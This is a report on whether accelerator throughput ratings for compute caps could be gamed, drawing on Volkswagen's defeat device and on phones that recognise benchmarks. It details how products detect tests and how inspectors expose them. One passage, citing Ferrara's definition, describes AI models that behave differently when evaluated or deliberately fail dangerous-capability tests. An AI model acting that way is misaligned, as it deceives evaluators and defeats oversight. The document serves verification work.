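# Benchmark manipulation by hardware vendors as a warning for throughput-based accelerator ratings

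## Throughput ratings and why a state might want a low one

A throughput rating is a figure for how much arithmetic a computer chip can do per second. The United States uses these ratings to decide which chips for artificial intelligence (AI) need an export licence, and some proposed international agreements would use them to limit the computing power that anyone may hold or run without supervision. A government can calculate the rating from the chip's design or use a rating test, in which the chip's measured performance determines how much computing power it counts for. Makers of cars, phones and processors, who had a stake in their test results, have all sold products that behaved differently under test than in use, mostly to look better. Under a cap, meaning an agreed upper limit on the total computing power a state may hold, a state would have a reason to make its chips look slow, because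 lower ratings would let it hold more of them.

### What an accelerator does, and how much of its speed arrives

An AI model consists largely of big tables of numbers, its parameters, and training or running a model mostly means multiplying such tables together. An accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 NVL, for example, has 528 small units that multiply and add blocks of numbers. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), these units can together reach 835 trillion operations per second on numbers 16 bits (binary digits) long. That figure is the chip's peak specification, the highest arithmetic rate the design allows. It follows from the number of units, the work each does per clock tick, and the clock speed, so it can be calculated without running the chip.

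Delivered throughput is the amount of useful work a chip completes per second on a real workload. For language models, engineers count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The usual yardstick for the gap is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU (a FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines as follows:

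MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) ÷ peak operations per second

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of these to the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four to the backward pass, which corrects the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 420 billion operations per token. The standard H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so it could train such a model on at most about 2,350 tokens a second. The same guide advises engineers to aim for a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) above 40% of peak. Many serious runs fall short. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 settled at 21% of peak, or 18% on average including the slow warm-up after restarts.

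Much of the loss comes from waiting for memory. The H100 NVL can fetch 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so it has to perform about 214 operations on every byte it fetches (835 ÷ 3.9) before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Any workload with fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle. The H200 has the same peak as the H100, 989 trillion operations per second, but faster memory. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center, reports that the H200 processed 45% more images per second than the H100 when training an image classifier, and 13% more tokens when training a language model.

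Large models also have to run on many chips at once, and the chips lose time waiting for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the loss at 10–15% for exchanging data among 64 chips, plus another 15–25% in idle time when engineers split a model into four successive stages. Bad placement causes a larger loss, as scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can slow it down two- or threefold.

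Software also affects how much of its advertised throughput a chip delivers. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing AMD's MI300X against Nvidia's chips on plain matrix multiplication. The H100 reached about 720 trillion operations per second out of an advertised 989.5. The MI300X reached about 620 out of 1,307, even with a custom software build that an AMD engineer had assembled by hand. So it was 14% slower than the H100 despite an advertised peak a third higher. One bug made two commands for the same multiplication run at different speeds, because one called an older, unoptimised AMD library. Nvidia's chips can have software problems too. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), the B200 served a 70-billion-parameter model about a quarter faster than the newer B300, and one of two B300 machines missed its response-time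 targets pending a production software release for that chip.

Finally, an operator can slow an accelerator by lowering its power limit. The Erlangen group trained a language model on H100s at a range of power limits. At 400 watts the chips kept 82% of the throughput they had at their full 700 watts, and at 200 watts they kept 32%. MI300X chips did not reliably stay within limits below 400 watts.

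### Ratings calculated from the design

Governments have so far mostly avoided this tangle by rating chips on paper. The practice is old. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) swapped one calculated measure of computer speed for another, following an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. The bureau, which is part of the US Commerce Department, now rates AI chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP). Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

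TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the length of the longest number going into the multiplication. For the H100 at 16 bits, twice the MacTOPS is 989, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits the advertised rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The two results are nearly equal because chips tend to run twice as fast on numbers half as long.

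That near-constancy is useful because operation counts alone depend heavily on the number format. The Institute for Progress' *Emerging Technology* page estimates that, without chip exports or smuggling, the US would produce 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at 8 bits or at 4. Multiplying by bit length removes most of that variation. The US rule also uses a chip's highest TPP when the figure differs across bit lengths, and it excludes the inflated rates that chips reach by skipping zeros. The main control threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. The rule takes the operation rate from the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature, without measuring it, although a US rule of January 2026 has since brought testing into some export decisions.

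An H100-equivalent is the same idea with a reference chip as the unit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use it in a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. In their draft, one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. Any connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents has to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen times 15,824 is 253,184, and the draft adds up the TPP of the individual chips to see whether a cluster passes that figure. A cluster also crosses the line if its accelerator memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes. (The number 15,824 turns up twice in the draft, once as the TPP of one H100 and once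 as the combined trillions of operations per second of sixteen. Both are 989 × 16.)

This threshold limits the size of an unmonitored cluster, not what a state may own, but a national cap could use the same sum. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement can set its threshold in total operations, in operations per second or in TPP. The unit needs a precise definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database also counts in H100-equivalents but compares chips at 8 bits, so the same chip can have a different H100-equivalent value in the two systems.

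Scher and colleagues chose operations per second because they think arithmetic speed matters more for training than memory or anything else on the data sheet. They can tolerate some imprecision because their aim is to make illegal training on unmonitored chips hopelessly slow. They estimate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² operations, the size at which monitoring would begin. The run would take 7.3 days at the full 16-bit peak, or at half the 8-bit peak, and 18 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak. An error in this direction is harmless for a monitoring threshold because the real cluster is slower than the treaty's estimate.

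### The case for measuring instead

Under a cap on what a state may own, the same imprecision would leave some states with less real capacity than others. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and a state owns only MI300Xs. On paper each chip counts as 1.32 H100s, so the state may hold about 76,000. By the matrix multiplication rates that Patel and colleagues measured, each counts as 0.86, so the state may hold about 116,000. Its negotiators could fairly complain that the paper rating counts arithmetic their chips do not deliver. A rival could also fairly complain about a state with many H200s, which count the same as H100s but do more work.

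Such disputes are likely between the two countries that matter most. China relies increasingly on Huawei's Ascend chips and the United States on Nvidia's and Google's, and these chips differ in much more than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* put the peak-speed gap between the Ascend 910C and Nvidia's B200 at about threefold. Analysts are also moving away from peak figures in their own work. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index by Jason Li that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as peak speed.

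The calculated figure also involves more judgement than it seems to, because someone has to choose the clock speed. The reference page *peak FLOPS* lists three candidates for Nvidia's older A100: 1,410 MHz, the chip's maximum; 1,305 MHz, which Nvidia used because the chip can sustain it in a standard supercomputer test; and 1,095 MHz, the guaranteed base speed, which the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used. Using the base speed instead of the maximum lowers the calculated peak by 22%. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* documentation warns that theoretical maxima based on the top clock may not be realistic for all workloads.

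The industry already has experience measuring the performance of AI hardware. The consortium MLCommons published its latest round of training benchmarks, MLPerf Training v6.1, on 16 November 2026. However, MLPerf would need changes before a treaty could use it, because it measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and participants choose which tests to enter. AMD entered five of the seven, according to AMD's *Posts tagged Performance*.

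The harder problem is that a measured rating depends on the workload used to measure it. In *TurboGR* (2026), a study of recommendation systems on Huawei's Ascend 910B, a tiny model used 0.43% of the chips' peak and a much larger one used 39.34%. A treaty that named the wrong workload could misstate a chip's throughput by a factor of ninety. *Posts by Ben Sander* describes three figures that AMD now distinguishes for its chips: the peak; the highest rate the chip can sustain, found by searching over matrix sizes; and the typical rate over a fixed set of sizes chosen before the test. The third comes closest to what negotiators would want, but they would still have to agree on the set of sizes. They would also have to repeat the test, since a new software release can speed up an unchanged chip.

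The case for measured throughput is decent but not overwhelming. It is fairer between different kinds of hardware, but the rating depends on how the chip performs during the test, and the host (the state or firm whose chips are being tested) has a good deal of control over that.

### Who gains from which result

Sellers want high scores. When Patel and colleagues told AMD and Nvidia that they would publish their comparison on 20 December 2024, AMD asked them to wait so that they could include results from an unfinished development build. All the Nvidia results came from public releases. AMD's request was open, and the article printed both sets of AMD numbers. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the comparison, complains in *About InferenceX* that benchmark participants often submit software "purpose-built for the benchmark itself". Some phone makers went further and had their devices recognise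 the benchmark program.

A state under a cap wants its chips to score low. If the cap is C and a chip's rating is a fraction r of what it can really do, the state ends up with real computing power of C ÷ r. Chips that show 80% of their ability in the test give the state 25% more computing power than the agreement allows, and chips that show half give it twice the allowance. In both cases, the inspector (the party that runs or checks the test) can still count every chip in the declared inventory.

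Export controls have already given companies a reason to want low ratings for their chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes firms "sliding just under thresholds" in the American chip rules to keep selling. That was legal, but a state that wanted to cheat would keep fast chips that rate as slow ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that some parties may see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement. They assume that verification must withstand well-resourced states, which could alter their own chips and the software on them.

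A state may instead want a high rating, so that rivals believe its computing power is formidable, whether for deterrence or prestige. The evidence for this motive is thin, but CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that computing power should be the principal unit of measurement in the technological competition between the United States and China, and it estimated 14.3 million American accelerators against 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025. A government that knows others make such comparisons might dislike a low official rating. It could also boast of peak specifications in public while its chips post modest results in the confidential test. A firm that exports the same chip would find this harder, because its customers will publish what the chip can do.

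An inspector enforcing a cap would have to worry about scores that are too low, whereas commercial benchmarkers worry mainly about scores that are too high. The hardware being tested would also belong to the party that gains most from a low score, which raises the question of whether anyone could trust the rating.

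## Emissions defeat devices and the definition of test detection

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly found defeat devices in vehicles since the 1970s, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). Roughly, a defeat device makes a car's emission controls work better in the official test than on the road. The best-documented example is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which relied on test detection, meaning it recognised from several cues that the car was probably in a laboratory. Lawmakers had defined defeat devices years before the Volkswagen scandal, and their definition is wider and more useful than "software that spots a test".

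### What the law counts as a defeat device

The US rules define a defeat device in two steps, starting with the auxiliary emission control device (AECD), which is not improper in itself. An AECD is any element of design that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, gear or "any other parameter" to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off some part of the emission controls. EPA's *Definitions* (section 86.1803-01 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations) counts software and calibration settings as elements of design.

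An AECD becomes a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. There are four exceptions:

- The official driving cycles already include those conditions to a substantial degree, so the test captures the effect.
- The vehicle needs the AECD for protection against damage or accident.
- The AECD does no more than starting the engine requires.
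- The AECD is for emergency vehicles only, and keeps them from losing power when the emission controls malfunction.

European law defines defeat devices in one step, with nearly the same result. Under Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, a defeat device is anything that fits the American description of an AECD and makes emission controls less effective in normal use. Article 5(2) bans such devices, with exceptions for engine protection and safe operation, for starting, and for conditions that the test procedures substantially include. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) compared the two texts for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, and called the differences "minute and immaterial".

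Neither definition mentions recognising a test or requires an intention to cheat. A control that weakens the exhaust cleaning whenever the outside air is cold can be a defeat device even if its designers never thought about the laboratory. A regulator therefore has to show that a sensor-driven control makes the car pollute more in ordinary driving, and then deal with the exceptions, but does not have to prove what the engineers intended.

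The two systems required very different paperwork. An American applicant has to list every AECD on the car, state what it senses and controls, and explain why any that weakens the emission controls is not a defeat device. If the EPA opens an investigation, its rules require the manufacturer to show that the design does not unnecessarily reduce emission control. The European rules in force when the scandal broke had no close equivalent. According to Muncrief and colleagues, they did not specify how a manufacturer should claim an exception, who should review the claim, or by what criteria. A carmaker that did not disclose a switch had therefore broken an American rule before anyone argued about engine protection, while the European case was almost entirely about that argument.

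### The dispute over engine protection

Volkswagen's witnesses told a committee of the British House of Commons that the EU regulation did not oblige manufacturers to declare software or forbid a car to recognise an approval test. They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine to reduce the formation of nitrogen oxides (NOx), was not part of the emission control system on the older diesels. Muncrief and colleagues point out that it was the main NOx control on those cars, so excluding it would have left very little for the ban on defeat devices to cover.

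Other manufacturers relied on the exception for engine protection. Swiss engineers found that a BMW 320d emitted 154 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the official test, under the European limit of 180. When they repeated the driving pattern on the road after restarting a hot engine, it emitted 428. BMW answered that recirculation had to drop for a while after a hot restart to protect parts such as the particulate filter, and that the weather in Bern had been cold, around 10 °C. Renault told the French government that its cars cut back recirculation below 17 °C and above 35 °C. Daimler also pointed to outside temperature.

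Muncrief and colleagues found these explanations hard to understand from an engineering standpoint. A thermostat keeps a running engine at around 90 °C in any weather, so a control that protected the engine would more naturally measure coolant, intake or exhaust temperature than outside air temperature. The temperature ranges were also very narrow. The average temperature in Paris is below 17 °C 83% of the time, so Renault's "exceptional" condition was normal there.

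The ICCT had commissioned the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, so it was not neutral, but anyone can check the argument about Parisian weather. The manufacturers were right that running clean all the time could wear out the hardware. Recirculation produces more soot, which fills up the particulate filter, and New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, against a required 120,000. The question was whether this excused the software or meant that the manufacturer should have fitted better hardware.

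The problem went far beyond Volkswagen. After the scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the NOx limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. These results caused much less outrage than Volkswagen's conduct, partly because the other carmakers had not hidden their devices and claimed to be exempt.

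The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the definitions in December 2020, in case C-693/18. Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2021), a law firm's newsletter, explains that a French court needed the key terms defined for the prosecution of an unnamed "Company X" for deceiving its customers. Agence Europe's *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal* reports that the court read "emission control system" broadly enough to include strategies that work inside the vehicle, as well as equipment that treats the exhaust. This definition covers recirculation. The court also held that preventing wear and clogging does not count as protecting the engine from damage. In 2022 it applied the same reasoning to software that kept recirculation fully effective only between 15 °C and 33 °C, and added that no exception could cover a device that had to operate for most of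 the year. Lawsuits over such temperature ranges have continued.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory

An official emissions test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a published speed profile second by second. The main American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators fix all this so that any laboratory can repeat the test and get a comparable result. The manufacturer therefore also knows exactly what a test looks like from inside the car.

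The statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice explains why the company used a defeat device. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where much stricter NOx limits would apply from 2007. Their supervisors realised that they could not design a car that would both meet the limits and attract enough American buyers. The engineers borrowed a software function from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. One of them warned colleagues by email that it was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it in that form. In November 2006 others raised objections with the head of engine development, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught.

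Outsiders learned how the function worked by studying the software. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine control unit, a small Bosch computer that governs fuel injection and recirculation, among other things. They got Bosch's internal documentation from car-tuning enthusiasts, who trade it online, and firmware (the unit's built-in software) from the same enthusiasts and Volkswagen's website for repair shops. Because they could not get the documents directly from Bosch, they checked that key parts matched the code in the firmware.

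The documents called the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that misleadingly suggested it dealt with engine noise. When the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 °C and 140 °C and that air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start in almost any place met these conditions, and the car then began its journey in test mode. It stayed in that mode until something ruled out a test, such as too much time since the driver first pressed the accelerator or too many engine revolutions.

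From about May 2007, the software also compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. It stored pairs of curves, each giving the minimum and maximum distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test cycle. One pair closely followed FTP-75, and a car driven ten kilometres in the first five minutes would soon fall outside it. Once the car had been outside each stored pair at some point, the software switched to road mode for the rest of the drive. The earliest version the researchers examined had no such curves, a later one had seven pairs, and the most elaborate had ten.

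Contag and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as two personalities. The acoustic condition selected one of two sets of values at many points in the engine software, including those controlling fuel injection. In the larger 3.0-litre engines, developed by Audi, the software also varied the dose of urea solution that the car sprayed into its exhaust to break down NOx. Full doses on the road would have required more frequent refills and a bigger tank, which would have left less room in the boot.

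Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the detector was keeping cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long periods. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then decided to start the cars in road mode and to add the angle of the steering wheel as a better cue, because nobody steers on a dynamometer. A supervisor approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

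In the code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out three of the ten profiles. One of the three was loose enough to match ten known test cycles, and the steering check compensated for this. The researchers date the ten-profile firmware from 2009, four years before the approval described in the plea agreement. Both dates can be right if the steering check was already in the software but unused, which fits the agreement's statement that the supervisor authorised its activation.

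### How it came out, and how far it had spread

The ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. Two of the three cars the university drove were Volkswagens with the 2.0-litre engine, and these emitted up to about 40 times the NOx that the American test allowed. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. They formed a task force, and for more than a year the company offered regulators explanations and repairs while hiding the real cause. California's regulator, working with the EPA, ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions.

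Volkswagen admitted using the defeat device shortly before the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The notice listed the cues as steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and barometric pressure. These fit the firmware well. In November another notice covered the 3.0-litre cars, whose software used a timer that matched the length of FTP-75. Volkswagen first denied that this was a defeat device, then told the agency that all its American 3.0-litre diesels had contained one since 2009. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the American total was about 590,000 vehicles, and in January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It acknowledged similar software in some 11 million cars worldwide.

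Measurements proved that the cars were much dirtier on the road than in the test, but regulators did not learn why for about eighteen months. Volkswagen used that time to suggest innocent explanations.

To see how widespread the device was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched firmware for the characteristic curve checks. They ran it on 926 firmware images (complete copies of a control unit's software) and found a potential defeat device in 406. This 44% rate can't be applied to diesel cars in general, because much of the collection came from Volkswagen's repair website and each image is a software version, not a car model. The findings do show that Volkswagen maintained and refined the device over eight years and across more than a dozen models. The researchers also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

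The evidence indicated that Bosch wrote the code in both cases. According to UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Volkswagen and Fiat enabled it by entering the numbers. This division of labour matters to anyone inspecting a product made by several companies, because the supplier can honestly describe a general-purpose function while its customer decides what the function does.

Detection can be simpler than this. Between 1991 and 1995 General Motors built Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the software needed only the air conditioning signal to detect that no test was under way. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

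### A test with three parts

Emissions law cannot simply be copied into other fields, since it is written around exhaust systems. In May 2026 Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, proposed a general version. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, mainly has AI models in mind that behave differently when someone evaluates them. The definition has three parts, and a product must meet all of them:

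- **Discriminator:** some observable property, π, is more common in the test than in use, or less common. In symbols, P_test(π) ≠ P_use(π).
- **Concealed swap:** the product behaves differently depending on π, so M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the product nor its operator has declared π as a trigger.
- **Gap:** the product does better on the test's stated criterion, φ, than it does in use. On average, φ in the test minus φ in use is at least some positive amount Δ.

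For Volkswagen, π could be a steering wheel that stays straight while the car drives for kilometres. M is the engine's behaviour under its two sets of values, and φ is staying under the NOx limit. Ferrara's definition, like the legal ones, does not require intention, so it covers a mechanism that emerged by itself during the training of an AI model as well as one that an engineer installed.

The gap condition needs care when the aim is to look weak. If φ were an accelerator's speed, a chip that ran slowly in the test and quickly afterwards would have a negative gap, and the formula would not flag the device an inspector was looking for. Ferrara meets the same problem with AI models that deliberately fail tests of dangerous abilities, and solves it by separating the stated criterion from the intended purpose. Such a model satisfies the stated criterion, which is approval for release, but defeats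 the purpose, which is to measure accurately what it can do. For a rating test under a cap, φ would have to be something like "counts for little computing power". That works, but whoever applies the formula must first work out which result the host wants.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a host openly declares that its chips run under a reduced power limit, which slows them and so lowers their rating. This limit is not a defeat device under Ferrara's definition, because the host has concealed nothing. Under American emissions law, disclosure allows the EPA to judge an AECD, but the agency can still reject it. The American approach suits a cap better, because the host could raise a declared limit the day after the test, and the rating would then be just as wrong as if the host had lied. An inspector should either rate the chip at its fastest setting or find a way to lock the slower one.

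Chips also slow down to avoid overheating, and this is harder to judge. A limit that follows the chip's own temperature, and works the same way in the test hall as in service, is the ordinary engineering that the engine-protection exception is meant for. But a temperature threshold can also act as a test detector. If the test hall is warm and the host's own building is cold, a suitably chosen threshold will slow the chip only in the test hall, with no code that refers to a test. The ICCT's objection to the carmakers suggests a check. Protection should depend on the temperature of the part at risk, not on the weather, so an inspector could cool the chip properly and rule out heat as the reason for the slowdown if its speed doesn't recover.

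Some products perform worse or better outside the test without any switch. The Huawei chip in *TurboGR* would look weak in a rating test that used a tiny model, even though nobody would have rigged anything. Ferrara excludes such cases from the definition because no property of the input triggers the change. That seems too quick, because model size is a property of the input, it can differ between test and use, the chip's speed depends on it, and the host need not have declared it. Read literally, the definition would count this chip as a defeat device.

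The American rules avoid the problem because they start from the auxiliary emission control device (AECD), a part that senses something for the purpose of adjusting the emission controls. The same requirement would fix Ferrara's definition, since a difference in results would not be enough without a mechanism that reads a cue and selects a different way of running. For a rating test, then, a defeat device is best understood as a hidden mechanism that detects the test and changes the chip's behaviour, so that the result misrepresents normal use. If a chip does badly on a badly chosen workload, the tester should choose a better workload rather than accuse the vendor of cheating.

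### Pushing a number down to fit under a limit

Phones that speed up when they recognise a benchmark work in much the same way as Volkswagen's software. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) groups the two together and looks for formal ways to tell such software from clean software. The motives differ, though, and Volkswagen's is a much better guide to how a state under a cap might behave.

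A phone maker wants a high benchmark score but can still sell a phone that scores somewhat lower. Volkswagen could not sell a car in the United States that measured above the legal limit of 43.5 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, so it lowered the emissions measured in the test. Because the car complied only during the half hour in the laboratory, Volkswagen kept the boot space, longer service intervals and reduced filter wear that it would have lost by complying on the road. A state that slowed its chips for a rating test would make a similar trade on even better terms, since a few hours of lost computing are worth very little compared with years of extra capacity.

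A low reading also looks normal. Volkswagen's test results were what a clean car would have produced, and they aroused no suspicion for years. A slow accelerator would not stand out either, because chips fall well short of their peak specification for many legitimate reasons.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the host would control the accelerators being inspected. West Virginia University could test the cars on public roads without asking Volkswagen, and regulators have since added road measurements to their own checks. Accelerators under a cap would sit in the host's buildings, and the host would decide who gets in. Volkswagen also had to build its detector into hundreds of thousands of cars sold to the public, so researchers could later extract it from the firmware. A state would know when inspectors were coming, so its staff could change a setting before they arrived and change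 it back after they left, without leaving a test detector in the chip.

That makes the American disclosure rule worth borrowing. An agreement could require the host to list every function and setting that changes a chip's speed, along with its trigger and purpose. A host determined to cheat would omit the important one, but an inspector who found an undeclared control would then have proof of a violation, without having to establish what the control was for or spend eighteen months hearing explanations.

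## Phones and televisions that recognise a benchmark

Volkswagen's engineers needed timers, distance curves and eventually the steering angle to detect a test. Phone makers had an easier job, because every Android app has a name and anyone can look up the names of popular benchmarks. Since 2013 reviewers have repeatedly caught phones that check for those names and run faster when they find one. Reviewers can easily expose the trick by running the same benchmark under a different name. Accelerators have the same kind of clock and power controls as phones, so a few lines of configuration could distort their speed tests in the same way.

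### How a phone sets its speed

A processor does more work per second at a higher clock speed, but a higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage. Power rises in proportion to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage, so if a 10% faster clock needs 10% more voltage, the chip draws about a third more power (1.1 × 1.1² = 1.33). All of that power turns into heat, which a thin phone sheds slowly.

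The phone therefore adjusts its speed all the time. Software called the governor raises the clock speed and voltage when there is work to do and lowers them when there isn't. A scheduler assigns tasks to processor cores, since many phones have some fast cores and some that use less power. When the chip reaches its temperature limit, the phone overrides both and cuts the clock speed, which engineers call throttling.

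Since all this happens in software, a manufacturer can make exceptions for particular apps. A file on the phone can pair an app's name with instructions, such as to hold the clock at its maximum or to tolerate more heat. This can be reasonable for a camera app that needs a burst of speed, but it misleads buyers when the file lists a benchmark and the apps they use don't get the same treatment.

### Samsung's Galaxy S4

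In July 2013 Andrei Frumusanu, a member of the Beyond3D forum, alleged that Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran its graphics chip at top speed only for benchmarks. Klug and Lal Shimpi (2013), in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, checked this for the review site AnandTech by reading the graphics clock while they ran different apps on the international version of the phone. Even demanding games ran at 480 MHz, but the benchmarks AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1 ran at 532 MHz.

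A newer version of GLBenchmark did not trigger the higher speed, although its developer confirmed that the low-level tests in both versions were identical. In the reviewers' comparison, the phone drew 43.2 million triangles per second in the old version, 14% more than the 37.9 million it drew in the new one.

The main processor also behaved oddly, never dropping below 1.2 GHz while the old version was open, even when the benchmark sat idle at its menu. Klug and Lal Shimpi found the names of several benchmarks and the word "BenchmarkBooster" inside one of Samsung's system apps. GLBenchmark was not among the names, so they had not found the whole mechanism.

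In November 2013, Futuremark, which made the 3DMark benchmark, removed phones with suspicious scores from its rankings (*3DMark delists Android devices with suspicious scores*, 2013). A class action over the Galaxy S4 eventually cost Samsung $13.4 million, according to Frumusanu's *Mobile Benchmark Cheating* (2020).

### The same program under another name

The Galaxy S4 comparison depended on luck, because two versions of a benchmark happened to contain the same tests and the phone recognised only one. Testers now create that situation on purpose. The benchmark's developer makes a renamed copy of the app and either keeps it in-house or gives it to a trusted reviewer. This copy is a disguised workload, a test altered or renamed so that the product cannot recognise it. The tester runs the original and the copy on the same phone and compares the scores.

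Both copies do the same work on the same chip with the same phone software, so a better chip or a strange workload can't explain a gap between them. Neither can the governor's ordinary response to load, since a phone that speeds up only because the work is heavy will speed up equally for both copies.

Chance or heat could still explain a gap between the two copies' scores. UL's *How to benchmark the performance of your mobile device* gives the normal spread between repeated runs as about 3% for a consistent phone in a well-controlled environment, and warns that hot phones can score lower on successive runs. Always running the public copy first could therefore produce a false gap, so it makes sense to let the phone cool between runs and to alternate the order.

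Testers have reported gaps far too big for that. In 2014, Huawei's Ascend P7 scored 28% higher in the public version of a 3DMark test (7,462) than in a renamed copy (5,816), according to AnandTech's *Examining Huawei's Benchmark Optimizations in the Ascend P7*.

### Huawei's exemption from throttling

Four years later Huawei was caught again, with a much larger gap. Frumusanu and Cutress (2018), in *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, tested the Honor Play, a phone from Huawei's sub-brand Honor, with public and private copies of a graphics benchmark. The phone ran 91% faster and drew 95% more power with detection on, reaching 127.36 frames per second at 8.57 watts, compared with 66.54 frames per second at 4.39 watts with detection off. UL (2018) then tested Huawei phones in its own laboratory and found scores up to 47% higher in the public version of 3DMark than in the private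 one.

Earlier manufacturers had mostly raised clock speeds for benchmarks or held them at the maximum. According to Frumusanu's *The Raw Benchmark Numbers*, Huawei's new software instead throttled apps harshly to keep the phone cool but exempted benchmarks, so only the benchmarks ran at the speed Huawei advertised. Frumusanu objected to the exemption but approved of the throttling, because Huawei's recent graphics chips had used far too much power.

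The exemption hid differences between products. Three phones with the same chip scored almost identically when they recognised the benchmark, but their scores differed more in the private copies because the larger and more expensive P20 Pro could get rid of more heat. The exemption also misled reviewers. AnandTech had to correct 3DMark scores in its past reviews because it had not been using a private copy.

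Frumusanu and Cutress found that the cheating mostly did not affect their scores for sustained performance, which they measured after the phone had warmed up. Long tests limit this kind of cheating because a phone can run too fast only until it overheats. They would not help an inspector who was worried about low scores, because a chip can run below full speed indefinitely.

### MediaTek's "Sports Mode"

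In 2020 Frumusanu noticed that an Oppo phone with an old MediaTek chip, the Helio P95, was outscoring a related Oppo phone with a much newer and more powerful chip. He asked UL for a disguised copy of PCMark, a benchmark that imitates everyday tasks such as writing and photo editing. The phone scored 30% higher overall on the public version than on the disguised one, and up to 75% higher in individual parts.

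The cause was in a configuration file that anyone with access to the phone's firmware could read. It listed popular benchmarks by name and assigned many of them a "Sports Mode", which kept the memory controller at its top frequency and made the processor cores speed up sooner and stay fast for longer. Frumusanu found nearly identical lists in firmware for phones from Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi, Realme, iVoomi and Sony, going back to a 2016 model. A version of the Oppo phone with a chip from MediaTek's competitor Qualcomm showed no cheating. Both facts suggest that the cheating originated with MediaTek, which supplies phone makers with basic software along with its chips.

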